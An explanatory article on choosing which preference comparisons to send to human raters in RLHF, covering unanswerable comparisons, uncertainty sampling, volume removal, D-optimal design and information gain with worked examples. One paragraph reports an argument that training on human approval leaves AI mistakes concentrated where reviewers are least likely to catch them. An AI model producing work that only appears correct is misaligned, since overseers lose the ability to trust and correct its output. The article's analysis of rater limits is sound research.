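# Choosing which comparisons to send to human raters when some cannot be answered

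## How comparisons train a model, and what makes one unanswerable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system from people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for what the system should do. A human rater looks at two outputs, such as two answers to the same question or two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. Each request to choose is called a comparison, or query. Developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores outputs. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

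Human answers are slow and expensive compared with computation, so developers have good reason to choose comparisons carefully. A common approach is to ask about the pairs on which the reward model is least certain. This assumes that the rater can answer, but sometimes the two outputs look the same, or judging them takes knowledge the rater doesn't have. A comparison is unanswerable when the available raters' answers carry no reliable information about the preference the developers want to measure. Raters often answer such comparisons anyway, and the dataset records their guesses in the same way as informed choices.

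### From two outputs to a trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players this way. Their pipeline is a convenient one to follow because each step is easy to picture:

1. The system acts, and the program keeps recordings of what it did.
2. An algorithm picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each clip one or two seconds long.
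3. A rater watches a pair and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or "can't tell". This took three to five seconds on average.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far. A tie counts half for each clip. The program throws "can't tell" answers away.
5. The system trains to raise its predicted score, which changes its behaviour and supplies new clips for step 2.

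The loop back to step 2 matters because the reward model captured only part of the goal when the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies continued indefinitely.

Language models are trained in much the same stages, with written responses in place of clips. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the procedure assumes the rater has a preference between the two responses, the task captures that preference, and pooling answers recovers the truth when raters disagree. An unanswerable comparison usually breaks one of the first two assumptions.

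Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference of 1 means a 73% predicted chance that the rater picks A. A difference of 3 would make it 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. If the rater picks A, training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is nearly three times as large because the model had given that choice only a 27% chance.

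The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so no single comparison can teach the reward model whether either output is any good. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complicated process, not as a claim that human values sit on one numerical scale. Christiano and colleagues also had to adjust the formula because, taken literally, it implies that raters never make mistakes when one clip is far better. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 95% prediction above to 91% and keeps any prediction from exceeding 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

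The pairs usually come from a pool. A collection of N clips contains N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 clips make 499,500. Nobody can label them all, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes about robot training. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show raters, and kept those on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most. Selecting pairs from a larger set is still normal practice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether ChatGPT users like answers that draw on stored facts about them. The researchers generated 100 candidate pairs per person and had a language model pick the 15 with the most substantial differences. According to slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course, well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of the labelling cost.

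Instead of selecting a pair from a pool, an algorithm can synthesise two behaviours to compare, whether or not the system would ever produce them. Christiano and colleagues noted a difficulty with an earlier method that could start the system from any state. In a complicated environment, a state picked at random is generally one that the system could never reach.

### Competence, and two sorts of error

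A rater's competence on a comparison is the probability that the rater's answer matches a reference answer. When a comparison has an objectively correct answer, that answer is the reference. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, assumes that outputs have a true quality that somebody could know in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. When the question is a matter of taste, the reference has to be the answer the rater would give with enough time and information. Competence depends on both the rater and the comparison. A lawyer may have a competence of 0.95 when comparing two contract clauses but 0.5, equivalent to a coin toss, when comparing two proofs in topology.

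Competence can also fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A majority vote is then even less likely to be right than a single rater, whereas above 0.5 it is more likely to be right. For example, if 101 raters answer the same comparison independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each rater has a competence of 0.6, half the time at 0.5, and about 2% of the time at 0.4.

Random errors, such as a slip of the finger, differ between raters or occasions, so they average out as answers accumulate. When raters share or repeat a mistake, the error is systematic, and more answers only make the wrong result look more certain. AISI lists several sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. The 10% allowance in Christiano and colleagues' formula covers only random error, because it treats a mistake as equally likely to favour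 either clip.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of the error in real ratings is biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, raters who were more consistent across similar prompts gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than less consistent raters. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain some of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the flipped verdicts show that the choice of whose answers to count can change the label. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

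### Kinds of unanswerable comparison

Comparisons fail for different reasons, and a "can't tell" button helps only with the failures that raters notice.

A comparison can be unanswerable because two outputs look alike but differ in something that matters. The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A rater can't see torque on a video, so the team removed the penalty. Had they kept it, a rater might have pressed "tie" for two strides that looked identical, unable to tell that one was far more wasteful. The reward model would then have learned to ignore wasted effort.

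**Unrecognisable or malformed options.** Suppose an algorithm starts a simulated robot in a random position, with its joints bent as they never would be in a real run, and asks a rater which of two such clips shows better walking. The clips are off-distribution for the rater, meaning unlike what the rater normally sees, and the instructions don't cover them. The strangeness is easy to see, so raters will probably notice it if they are paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person scored a chatbot reply at 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, although the reply only repeated the user's prompt word for word. They attributed the 47 to careless reading.

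A comparison can be unanswerable because raters lack the information, time or expertise to judge the options. Missing information is the easiest of these to spot. Christiano and colleagues told raters in a pendulum-balancing task to expect many "can't tells" where the pendulum had moved off the side of the screen. Lack of time is harder to recognise, since a rater who skims a long answer may think skimming was enough.

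Lack of expertise is the hardest to notice, because judges often need expertise to see that they lack it. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. These judges can still easily form a preference based on tidy formatting and confident comments. If the worse program is better presented, many judges will make the same mistake, and competence on that comparison may drop below 0.5.

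This failure is becoming more common as AI systems improve. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgement enters every stage of training, from curating data to auditing the finished system, while the systems increasingly work beyond what people can check unaided. One of the five bottlenecks they identify in human supervision is "expertise-limited verification". The workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by an overlapping group led by Voudouris, cites competition mathematics and coding as fields where AI systems already exceed human performance.

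Training may also make the gap harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that do safety research and learn from human approval. Approval rewards work that appears correct, so the mistakes that remain should be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it. The same mechanism should apply outside safety research, wherever a reward model has learned from people who couldn't check the work.

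**Both options may be too bad to rank.** In the pendulum task, both clips often show a pendulum that has already fallen. One may have fallen slightly further, but the difference doesn't matter. Raters notice this at once, and Christiano and colleagues told them to call such pairs ties. If the interface forces a choice, however, the rater must invent a reason. Even a tie teaches the model little, because Bradley-Terry works with differences between scores, so an answer of "equal" cannot show that both clips are failures.

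Raters can still compare two clips when both are bad. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robot comparisons from an untrained system that moved at random. Raters could rank many of these clips because the instructions gave a criterion that applied to clumsy robots as well as skilled ones. For the one-legged hopper, they were told to prefer whichever robot moved further right or, if that was a draw, whichever was higher.

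**Questions on which the rater has no settled preference.** Some people in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave the chatbot's reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This person would presumably have picked one just as readily if asked to compare two such greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to report. They chose the 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is.

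Raters seldom notice this failure in themselves. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, sometimes to be cooperative and sometimes to avoid looking ignorant. Other cases fall in between. One rater scored the same neutral chatbot answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such scores give some information about what the rater cares about, but they don't reliably predict how the rater will score the same answer next time.

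### Close calls

A close call is still answerable. The rater understands both outputs, can see what matters about them, and gives a useful answer by judging them about equally good.

Close calls account for a lot of the apparent disagreement between raters. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two human raters gave exactly the same verdict in only 44% of comparisons but contradicted each other in only 10%. In the other 46%, one rater chose a winner and the other called a tie. Close calls also account for some of the inconsistency within a single person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten ChatGPT users repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small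 (29 comparisons in the "slightly" group), but the difference is what one would expect if people waver mainly when the responses are close in quality. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" verdicts, which gives cleaner data but ignores what raters said about near-equals.

The reward model has no such way to tell the cases apart. If raters split evenly over a pair, Bradley-Terry can fit the split only by giving both outputs the same score. That is correct for two equally good summaries, but if the outputs are programs that the raters couldn't read, and one of them crashes, the same split trains the reward model to score the program that crashes as highly as the one that doesn't.

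## Why picking the most uncertain comparison leads to unanswerable ones

Uncertainty sampling, a simple and widely used way to choose which examples people label, selects the cases where the model's prediction is closest to 50%. This greatly reduces the labelling needed when the answers are reliable. But people often find the same cases hard, so a rater may be unable to choose between two responses that the reward model rates as equally likely to be preferred.

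### How uncertainty sampling works

Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the method's appeal with 400 points that form two slightly overlapping clouds on a plane, where a model has to predict which cloud a point belongs to. A model trained on 30 random points classified 70% of the others correctly, and one trained on 30 points picked by uncertainty sampling classified 90% correctly. Most of the random points lay well inside one cloud or the other, where the answer was obvious, while uncertainty sampling picked points near the decision boundary, the line where the model's prediction switches from one cloud to the other. The method also helped sort online posts into baseball and hockey, where 30 labels gave 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random selection.

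For comparisons, the decision boundary consists of the pairs to which the reward model gives equal scores. If p is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first output, the usual acquisition function is the entropy of the prediction:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Ranking pairs by entropy therefore ranks them by how close p is to 0.5.

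An untrained reward model predicts something near 50% for almost every pair, including pairs that any rater could easily judge, so uncertainty sampling does little harm at first. As the model trains on raters' answers, its predictions for easy pairs move towards 0% or 100%, and the algorithm stops choosing them. The pairs still near 50% are increasingly ones that people are also unsure about. Some contain outputs of about equal quality. Others are unlike the model's training data, and these are often unfamiliar to the rater too, because developers mostly train on the kind of output that raters normally see.

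The drift toward unanswerable comparisons gets worse when raters guess. If they can't judge a certain kind of legal argument and pick at random, the reward model's best prediction for a pair of such arguments is 50%. The entropy of that prediction stays at the maximum however many answers the raters give, so an algorithm that ranks pairs by entropy alone will keep choosing these pairs.

### Digits halfway between a 5 and a 7

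The computer scientists Eric Baum and Kevin Lang ran into this problem in the early 1990s. In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), Baum proposed training a neural network by requesting labels for inputs the algorithm generated. He expected such labels to be available for most problems of interest, for example "by appeal to a human expert".

Baum and Lang described the procedure in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. The algorithm takes one example from each of two classes and asks for the label of the point halfway between them. If the midpoint has the same label as the first example, a boundary must lie between the midpoint and the second example, so the algorithm asks about the middle of that half. Ten answers narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the original distance. The algorithm then shifts the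 boundary point it found slightly and searches again, until it has enough points to calculate that piece of the boundary. Nearly all of its questions are therefore about inputs close to a boundary.

When a formula supplied the labels, the procedure learned each of two test functions to 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, whereas 150 hours of the standard training method had produced networks that fitted only 90% of the training data.

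Lang and Baum then tried to use the algorithm to recognise handwritten digits, using labels from people. The midpoint between two images is their pixel-by-pixel average, so the midpoint between a 5 and a 7 is a faint 5 laid over a faint 7. According to Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Lang and Baum reported in 1992 that the questions were too difficult for people, whose answers were very inconsistent. A typical query showed a random-looking blur between two digits. Settles adds that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol.

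Inconsistent answers are especially damaging to binary search because each answer rules out half of the remaining line, so an early mistake puts every later question in the wrong part of it. It is also unclear what the correct answer would be, since nobody wrote the blurred image as a 5 or a 7. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, so they studied algorithms that accept "I don't know" as an answer.

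Made-up queries can work well when the answer doesn't come from a person. Settles describes a laboratory robot, reported by King and colleagues in 2004, that designed its own experiments on yeast. It mixed a growth medium, added a mutant strain and recorded whether the yeast grew. Even a mixture that no biologist would have thought to try gives an answer, because yeast either grows in it or doesn't. The materials cost a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have required.

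When humans do the labelling, the usual remedy is to select from a pool of real examples. This gets rid of the blurs, but uncertainty sampling still picks the most ambiguous examples in the pool, such as a badly written 5 that could pass for a 7.

### A formula that prefers identical options

Robotics researchers have often used a different acquisition function, called volume removal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this function can score an uninformative question as highly as a useful one.

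The method starts with many weighted hypotheses about what the user wants, such as that the user cares a lot about speed and little about avoiding obstacles. The user watches two trajectories, which are recordings of the robot's behavior from start to finish, and picks one. The method then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of that choice under that hypothesis. The total weight lost is called the volume removed, and the method looks for the question expected to remove the most volume.

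The proof is short for two options. Suppose the weights initially sum to 1, and let m be the average probability, across hypotheses, that the user picks the first trajectory.

1. If the user picks the first trajectory, the remaining weight is m, so the answer removes 1 − m. The chance of this is m.
2. If the user picks the second, the answer removes m. The chance of this is 1 − m.
3. The expected loss is m(1 − m) + (1 − m)m = 2m(1 − m). This is largest when m = ½, and its value is then ½.
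4. Now show the user the same trajectory twice. Every hypothesis gives the two copies equal scores, so every hypothesis predicts a 50% chance for each. Then m = ½, and the expected loss reaches its maximum.

Comparing two identical trajectories teaches the robot nothing, yet no other question can score higher. Either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis, so their relative weights don't change. The score is still high because it is calculated from the weights before they are rescaled to add up to 1. With K options instead of two, the maximum score is 1 − 1/K, and K identical trajectories reach it.

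Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that finding the best question is mathematically difficult, so the software tends to settle on one that is better than similar questions but not the best overall. Such questions are often more informative than the true optimum, so a better search could have produced worse questions.

Even when the two options differ, the difference may be too small for a rater to notice. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate. The preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the robot asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 would be better. A perfectly accurate answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference between the two speeds.

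The robot could cut the range at the same place by offering 2 and 8 metres per second, because the midpoint is still 5. Suppose a user's favourite speed is 3, and the user's score for a speed falls by 1 for every metre per second away from 3. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives this user a 55% chance of picking 4.9 over 5.1, but a 98% chance of picking 2 over 8. Volume removal rates the two questions equally, since m is ½ for both when all favourites are equally likely. Information gain rates the choice between 2 and 8 higher, because it also takes account of how sure the user would be.

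### Disagreement between reward models

Choosing the pairs on which reward models disagree most avoids the identical-options failure. Christiano and colleagues did this with three models, each trained on a different random sample of the raters' answers, drawn with replacement. They measured disagreement by the variance of the models' predictions for each pair.

Variance distinguishes two cases that entropy does not. If the three models predict 10%, 50% and 90%, their average is 50% and they disagree. If all three predict 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero, so the algorithm skips the pair. This always happens with two identical clips.

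Even so, the team called the method "a crude approximation". In an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes, they found that choosing queries by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. This doesn't show that the raters were at fault, since the method could also have chosen clips that mattered little to the task. The 2017 experiment involved robots and video games, so it is weak evidence about language models.

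The variance also doesn't reflect what raters can see. Because the program discarded "can't tell" answers, the reward models would have learned nothing from a pair in which the pendulum was off the screen. They could have kept disagreeing about similar pairs, which would have made the algorithm more likely to pick them.

### Selection for language models

More recent methods look for several qualities in a comparison at once. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight ways of choosing comparisons, using responses from three language models, and recommend one from classical statistics called D-optimal design. It measures what a single comparison contributes as

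p(1 − p) × (Φ₁ − Φ₂)(Φ₁ − Φ₂)ᵀ

Here Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the lists of numbers that represent the two outputs inside the reward model, just before it calculates their scores. The first factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so it favours pairs whose outcome is in doubt. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The second factor is a matrix, a table of numbers that records how the two outputs differ. The algorithm looks for a batch of comparisons whose matrices have a sum with a large determinant, which roughly means the batch covers many kinds of difference.

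Identical outputs contribute nothing under this formula because Φ₁ − Φ₂ is zero. But Φ₁ − Φ₂ is the difference between the reward model's representations of the outputs, and a rater may be unable to see it. Two long proofs could have very different representations and still look equally convincing to someone who can't follow either.

Shen and colleagues also found that every method they tested learned more efficiently when it could pair responses to different prompts, and that plain entropy sampling gained the most. Allowing these pairs gives an algorithm far more to choose from. With 500 prompts and ten responses to each, there are 22,500 pairs that share a prompt and millions that don't.

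Asking a person to compare responses to different prompts can be strange. Most people asked whether a clear recipe for lentil soup is better than a slightly muddled explanation of inflation would want to know what "better" means. Some of these comparisons do have sensible answers. A rater can probably agree that helping someone plan a burglary is worse than giving harmless advice about roses. Shen and colleagues also point out that two prompts may differ by only one word that doesn't change the meaning. They say that cross-prompt comparison is possible if people's choices reflect a single scale for every response to every prompt, but they accept that the scale may change so sharply between prompts that lessons from one don't carry over to another.

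Their experiments couldn't test that assumption because, to keep costs down, the team used existing reward models instead of people as annotators. A reward model gives every response a number, so it can compare the soup recipe with the explanation of inflation as easily as it compares two recipes. Reward models also supplied the reference scores for judging the results. The experiments are good evidence about how quickly one model can learn to copy another's rankings, but they don't show whether people can answer cross-prompt questions.

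Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour difficult comparisons more explicitly. They argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs because the aim is to predict the winner of every pair. Once the winner is clear, uncertainty about the size of the win doesn't matter.

Their simpler algorithm gives each pair an estimated score difference and a margin of error. It then sends raters the pair whose margin of error most exceeds the size of its estimated difference. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 and a margin of error of 2. The true difference should be between 1 and 5, so the first output wins and the pair needs no more labels. Another pair has an estimated difference of 0.2 and a margin of error of 1, so either output could still win. The algorithm chooses the second pair even though its margin of error is smaller.

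The supporting theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied and that answers follow a formula such as Bradley-Terry. Under those assumptions, enough answers will settle any comparison, though the number needed grows with the inverse square of the score difference. A difference of 0.1 takes roughly a hundred times as many answers as a difference of 1.

These assumptions are hard for human raters to meet. If each rater has a 51% chance of answering a comparison correctly, it takes nearly 7,000 independent answers before the majority has a 95% chance of being right. If each rater's chance is 50% or lower, no number of answers is enough. The estimated difference is small in all these cases, so the algorithm keeps selecting the comparison.

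Zhao and Jun tested this algorithm on a public Anthropic dataset of people's past choices between pairs of chatbot responses. When the algorithm requested a label, the program looked up the stored choice. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives. Plain uncertainty sampling was less accurate at first but nearly as accurate by the end. In a second test, the trained reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two other reward models evaluated the picks. The algorithm did better overall in both evaluations, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

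In a third test, on artificial data, Zhao and Jun created 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater would choose the better option in the hard pairs only 51 or 52% of the time. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs and neglected many of the easy ones. After 20,000 labels, it had confidently identified the winner in far fewer pairs than the other methods had. The simulated rater leaned slightly towards the right answer in every hard pair, so even those labels carried some information, whereas some labels from human raters might have carried none.

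### Why simulated raters are weak evidence

Computer scientists often call the source of labels an oracle, whether it is a formula or a person. Unlike a person, a formula returns an answer to any input. If a selection method picks nonsensical comparisons, the results may therefore look excellent when the rater is simulated.

Stored human choices are more realistic, but the guesses among them are not labeled. The algorithm can also select only from pairs that somebody has already answered, so a method that would send much stranger pairs to live raters cannot do so.

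Simulations are still useful for checking whether a method uses the answers it receives efficiently, because they are easy to repeat dozens of times and the experimenter knows the correct answers. But they aren't enough, as Baum and Lang's work shows. Their algorithm succeeded when a formula supplied the labels and failed when people did, although it chose questions by the same rule.

A more convincing test would use live raters, let them answer "can't tell", and show them some pairs twice to check for consistency. The results could easily reverse a ranking based on simulations. Suppose a selection method needs 1,000 answers to train a good reward model, while random selection needs 1,500. If raters answer every random question but reply "can't tell" to 40% of the selected ones, the selection method has to ask about 1,670 questions to get its 1,000 answers, which is more than random selection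 needs. If the interface forces a choice, the method appears to need only 1,000 questions, but about 400 of the labels are guesses.

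## Scoring comparisons by what the rater can tell us

A comparison is worth a rater's time if the algorithm can't predict the answer and the rater can give a clear one. Uncertainty sampling tests only the first condition. Information gain, which is how much one answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters, accounts for both. But its estimate of how hard the rater will find a question comes from a formula for how people choose, so a poor formula can give an unanswerable comparison a high score.

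### How information gain allows for difficulty

Suppose an algorithm assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about what a rater wants. Call the true hypothesis w and the rater's answer y. H(w) is the current entropy of the hypotheses, and H(w | y) is the expected entropy after the rater answers.

1. The information gain is H(w) − H(w | y), the uncertainty about the hypotheses before the answer minus the uncertainty expected after it.
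2. The total uncertainty about w and y together is the same whichever one the algorithm learns first. If it learns the hypothesis first, the total is H(w) + H(y | w). If it learns the answer first, the total is H(y) + H(w | y).
3. Setting these totals equal and rearranging gives

H(w) − H(w | y) = H(y) − H(y | w)

The right-hand side is easier to calculate, because a reward model can have millions of parameters while a comparison usually has two possible answers. Bıyık and colleagues estimate it by sampling hypotheses and averaging their predictions, which takes about as much computation as volume removal.

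H(y) is the entropy of the predicted answer, the same quantity that uncertainty sampling uses. H(y | w) is the entropy that would remain if the algorithm knew exactly what the rater wanted. It is high when a rater who knows what they want would still waver between the two options, so subtracting it lowers the score of questions that the rater would find hard.

Volume removal ranks a comparison between two copies of the same trajectory highest. H(y) and H(y | w) are both 1 bit for this comparison, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible score.

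### A worked example

A household robot has two equally likely hypotheses about its user. The user either mostly wants plates cleared quickly or mostly wants nothing spilled.

The robot could show two trajectories that are almost equally fast and equally careful. Under both hypotheses, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and the rater's uncertainty under each hypothesis is also 1 bit, so the information gain is 0 bits.

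It could instead show a fast trajectory that might spill something and a slow one that won't. A user who wants speed has a 95% chance of picking the fast trajectory, and a user who wants care has a 5% chance. The average is still 50%, so the predicted answer again has an entropy of 1 bit. But under either hypothesis the answer is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

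Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish between these questions, because the average prediction is 50% for both. If the user picks the fast trajectory in the second question, the probability of the speed hypothesis rises from 50% to 95%, while any answer to the first question would leave it at 50%.

### When the rater may be guessing

The calculation above assumes that the user can see what the trajectories do and relate it to what they want. A simple way to relax this is to suppose that the rater answers from knowledge with probability c and otherwise flips a coin. If a hypothesis gives a knowledgeable rater a chance p of picking the first option, the chance for this rater is

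c × p + (1 − c) × ½

Christiano and colleagues allow for 10% random answers, which amounts to fixing c at 0.9 for every comparison in this formula. A fixed value lowers all the scores but does little to change their order. To steer an algorithm away from unanswerable comparisons, c has to vary between comparisons, and somebody has to estimate it.

The rater's competence is higher than c because some guesses are right. In the example, a knowledgeable answer matches the user's real priority 95% of the time and a guess matches it half the time. With c = 0.4, competence is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. A prediction that is right 68% of the time has an entropy of 0.90 bits, so the gain drops from 0.71 bits to about 0.10.

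| Chance of answering from knowledge (c) | Competence | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gain falls much faster than competence does. A rater with a competence of 0.68 is right more than two-thirds of the time, but it would take at least eight such answers to supply as much information as one answer from a rater with a competence of 1.

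This can change which question the algorithm should choose. Suppose a second question separates the hypotheses less sharply, with predictions of 75% and 25%, but every rater understands it. Its gain is 0.19 bits. An algorithm that assumes c = 1 for every question chooses the first, which it scores at 0.71 bits. If c is actually 0.4 for the first question, the second has about twice its gain.

A wrong value of c also makes the algorithm update incorrectly on the answer. Suppose c is set to 1, but the rater can't judge the trajectories and flips a coin. The flip carries no information, yet it moves the algorithm's belief in one hypothesis from 50% to 95%. A second flip either cancels the first or raises the belief to 99.7%. After 100 flips, there is a 92% chance that the algorithm assigns at least 99.7% probability to one hypothesis, and half the time that hypothesis is wrong. With c correctly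 set to 0, its belief would have stayed at 50%.

A real reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so sound answers can dilute the effect of a few guesses. Sound answers help less when raters guess on a whole category of comparisons, because few of the sound answers will be about that category.

The formula also cannot represent competence below 0.5, because even a rater who always guesses is right half the time. If raters share a mistaken belief, their answers steadily push the algorithm towards the wrong hypothesis, and treating those answers as partly random only slows this down.

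### Testing easy questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues didn't estimate c. They used the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula and tested whether information gain would still produce easier questions than volume removal.

They began by simulating four systems: an abstract one governed by linear equations, a car sharing the road with another vehicle, a robot tossing capsules into baskets, and a Fetch robot (an arm on a wheeled base) reaching around obstacles. For each system, they generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories for the methods to choose from. They then simulated 100 users with different priorities. Information gain learned these priorities faster than volume removal in all four systems, whether or not users could answer "about equal".

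The simulated users also made far fewer mistakes on questions chosen by information gain than on those chosen by volume removal, especially early on. But information gain was only slightly better than choosing questions at random, so volume removal is a weak benchmark for how easy questions are to answer.

The study with people used the car, the tossing robot and a real Fetch robot. Fifteen people took part in the two simulated tasks and 12 in the Fetch task. They first ranked the features of the task, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question.

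After every question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the choice was easy. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. They also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't distinguish, while information gain produced few. This difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot but not for Fetch.

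Finally, participants in the car and tossing tasks watched two trajectories, each optimised for the priorities learned through one of the methods. They significantly preferred the one from information gain. The team didn't run this comparison for the Fetch robot because finding its best trajectory would have taken too much computation.

The study is small, but it used live raters, which most work on selection lacks. The final preferences suggest that the easier questions also taught the robot more. However, the study didn't compare information gain with random selection on people, and none of its tasks required expertise. Anyone can judge how a car drives, so the hard questions were mostly ones in which the options looked alike.

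### How the algorithm decides what is easy

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of its user model. The algorithm predicts how easy a question is from the gap between the scores that each hypothesis gives the two options, and never observes how easy the question actually is.

This works for two nearly identical trajectories, since a small gap in score often goes with a small visible difference. It can fail badly when the difference is real but the rater can't see it. Suppose every hypothesis scores one of two topology proofs 3 points higher than the other, but the hypotheses disagree about which. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater will pick the better proof 95% of the time, so the question looks easy and informative, even though a lawyer with no mathematical training could only guess.

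Bıyık and colleagues suggest learning a personal model of each user. They also suggest giving more weight to the rater's uncertainty, so that the algorithm favours easy questions more strongly. The extra weight would help with close calls but not with the proofs, which the algorithm already counts as easy.

### Charging for questions and knowing when to stop

An algorithm can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and choose the question with the highest result. Bıyık and colleagues say the penalty could reflect the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the user has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. Unlike the rater's uncertainty, the penalty needn't come from the choice formula, so a developer could set a larger one for long proofs because they take longer to read.

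The simulations assigned a lower cost to pairs that differed mainly in one feature. The cost was a constant, minus the largest difference in any feature, plus the second-largest. If two drives differ by 3 units in speed and the second-largest difference is 0.5, the cost is the constant minus 2.5, and the user mainly has to judge speed. If the second-largest difference is 2.8, the cost is the constant minus 0.2, and the user has to weigh speed against another feature.

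A cost also gives a stopping rule, which is to stop when even the best available question costs more than the information it is expected to provide. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is optimal for their objective. Because answers overlap in the information they provide, a question is on average no more informative after other answers than it would be now. So if the best question isn't worth asking now, no planned series of questions is either. In simulations with 100 test users, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

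The proof assumes that the expected gains are correct. If an algorithm is built on the mistaken assumption that raters can judge topology proofs, it will overestimate the value of the next comparison between such proofs, and may keep sending comparisons to raters long after it should have stopped.

### Why close calls return late in training

Information gain favours easy questions most strongly at the start, when the hypotheses make very different predictions. In the plate-clearing example, the hypotheses made confident, conflicting predictions. After many answers, the remaining hypotheses are similar and predict the same winner for every easy pair. Their predicted winners differ mostly for pairs with nearly equal scores.

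Let p be the predicted chance that the rater picks the first output, and let v be the variance of the score difference across the surviving hypotheses. When v is small, the information gain in bits is approximately

0.72 × p(1 − p) × v

Stanford's course slides give a closely related score for D-optimal design, log(1 + p(1 − p) × v), which ranks pairs in the same order. If v is 0.04, the gain is about 0.007 bits for a pair with p = 0.5 and about 0.001 bits for one with p = 0.95. The algorithm therefore ranks the close call higher, with about five times the gain.

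A person may find it very hard to identify the better output in that close call. A variance of 0.04 is a standard deviation of 0.2, and when two outputs' scores differ by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rater only a 55% chance of picking the better one. The expected information gain is tiny, but an algorithm that sends raters the pairs with the highest expected gain will still send this one. Requiring an expected gain of more than 0.01 bits per question would have prevented that.

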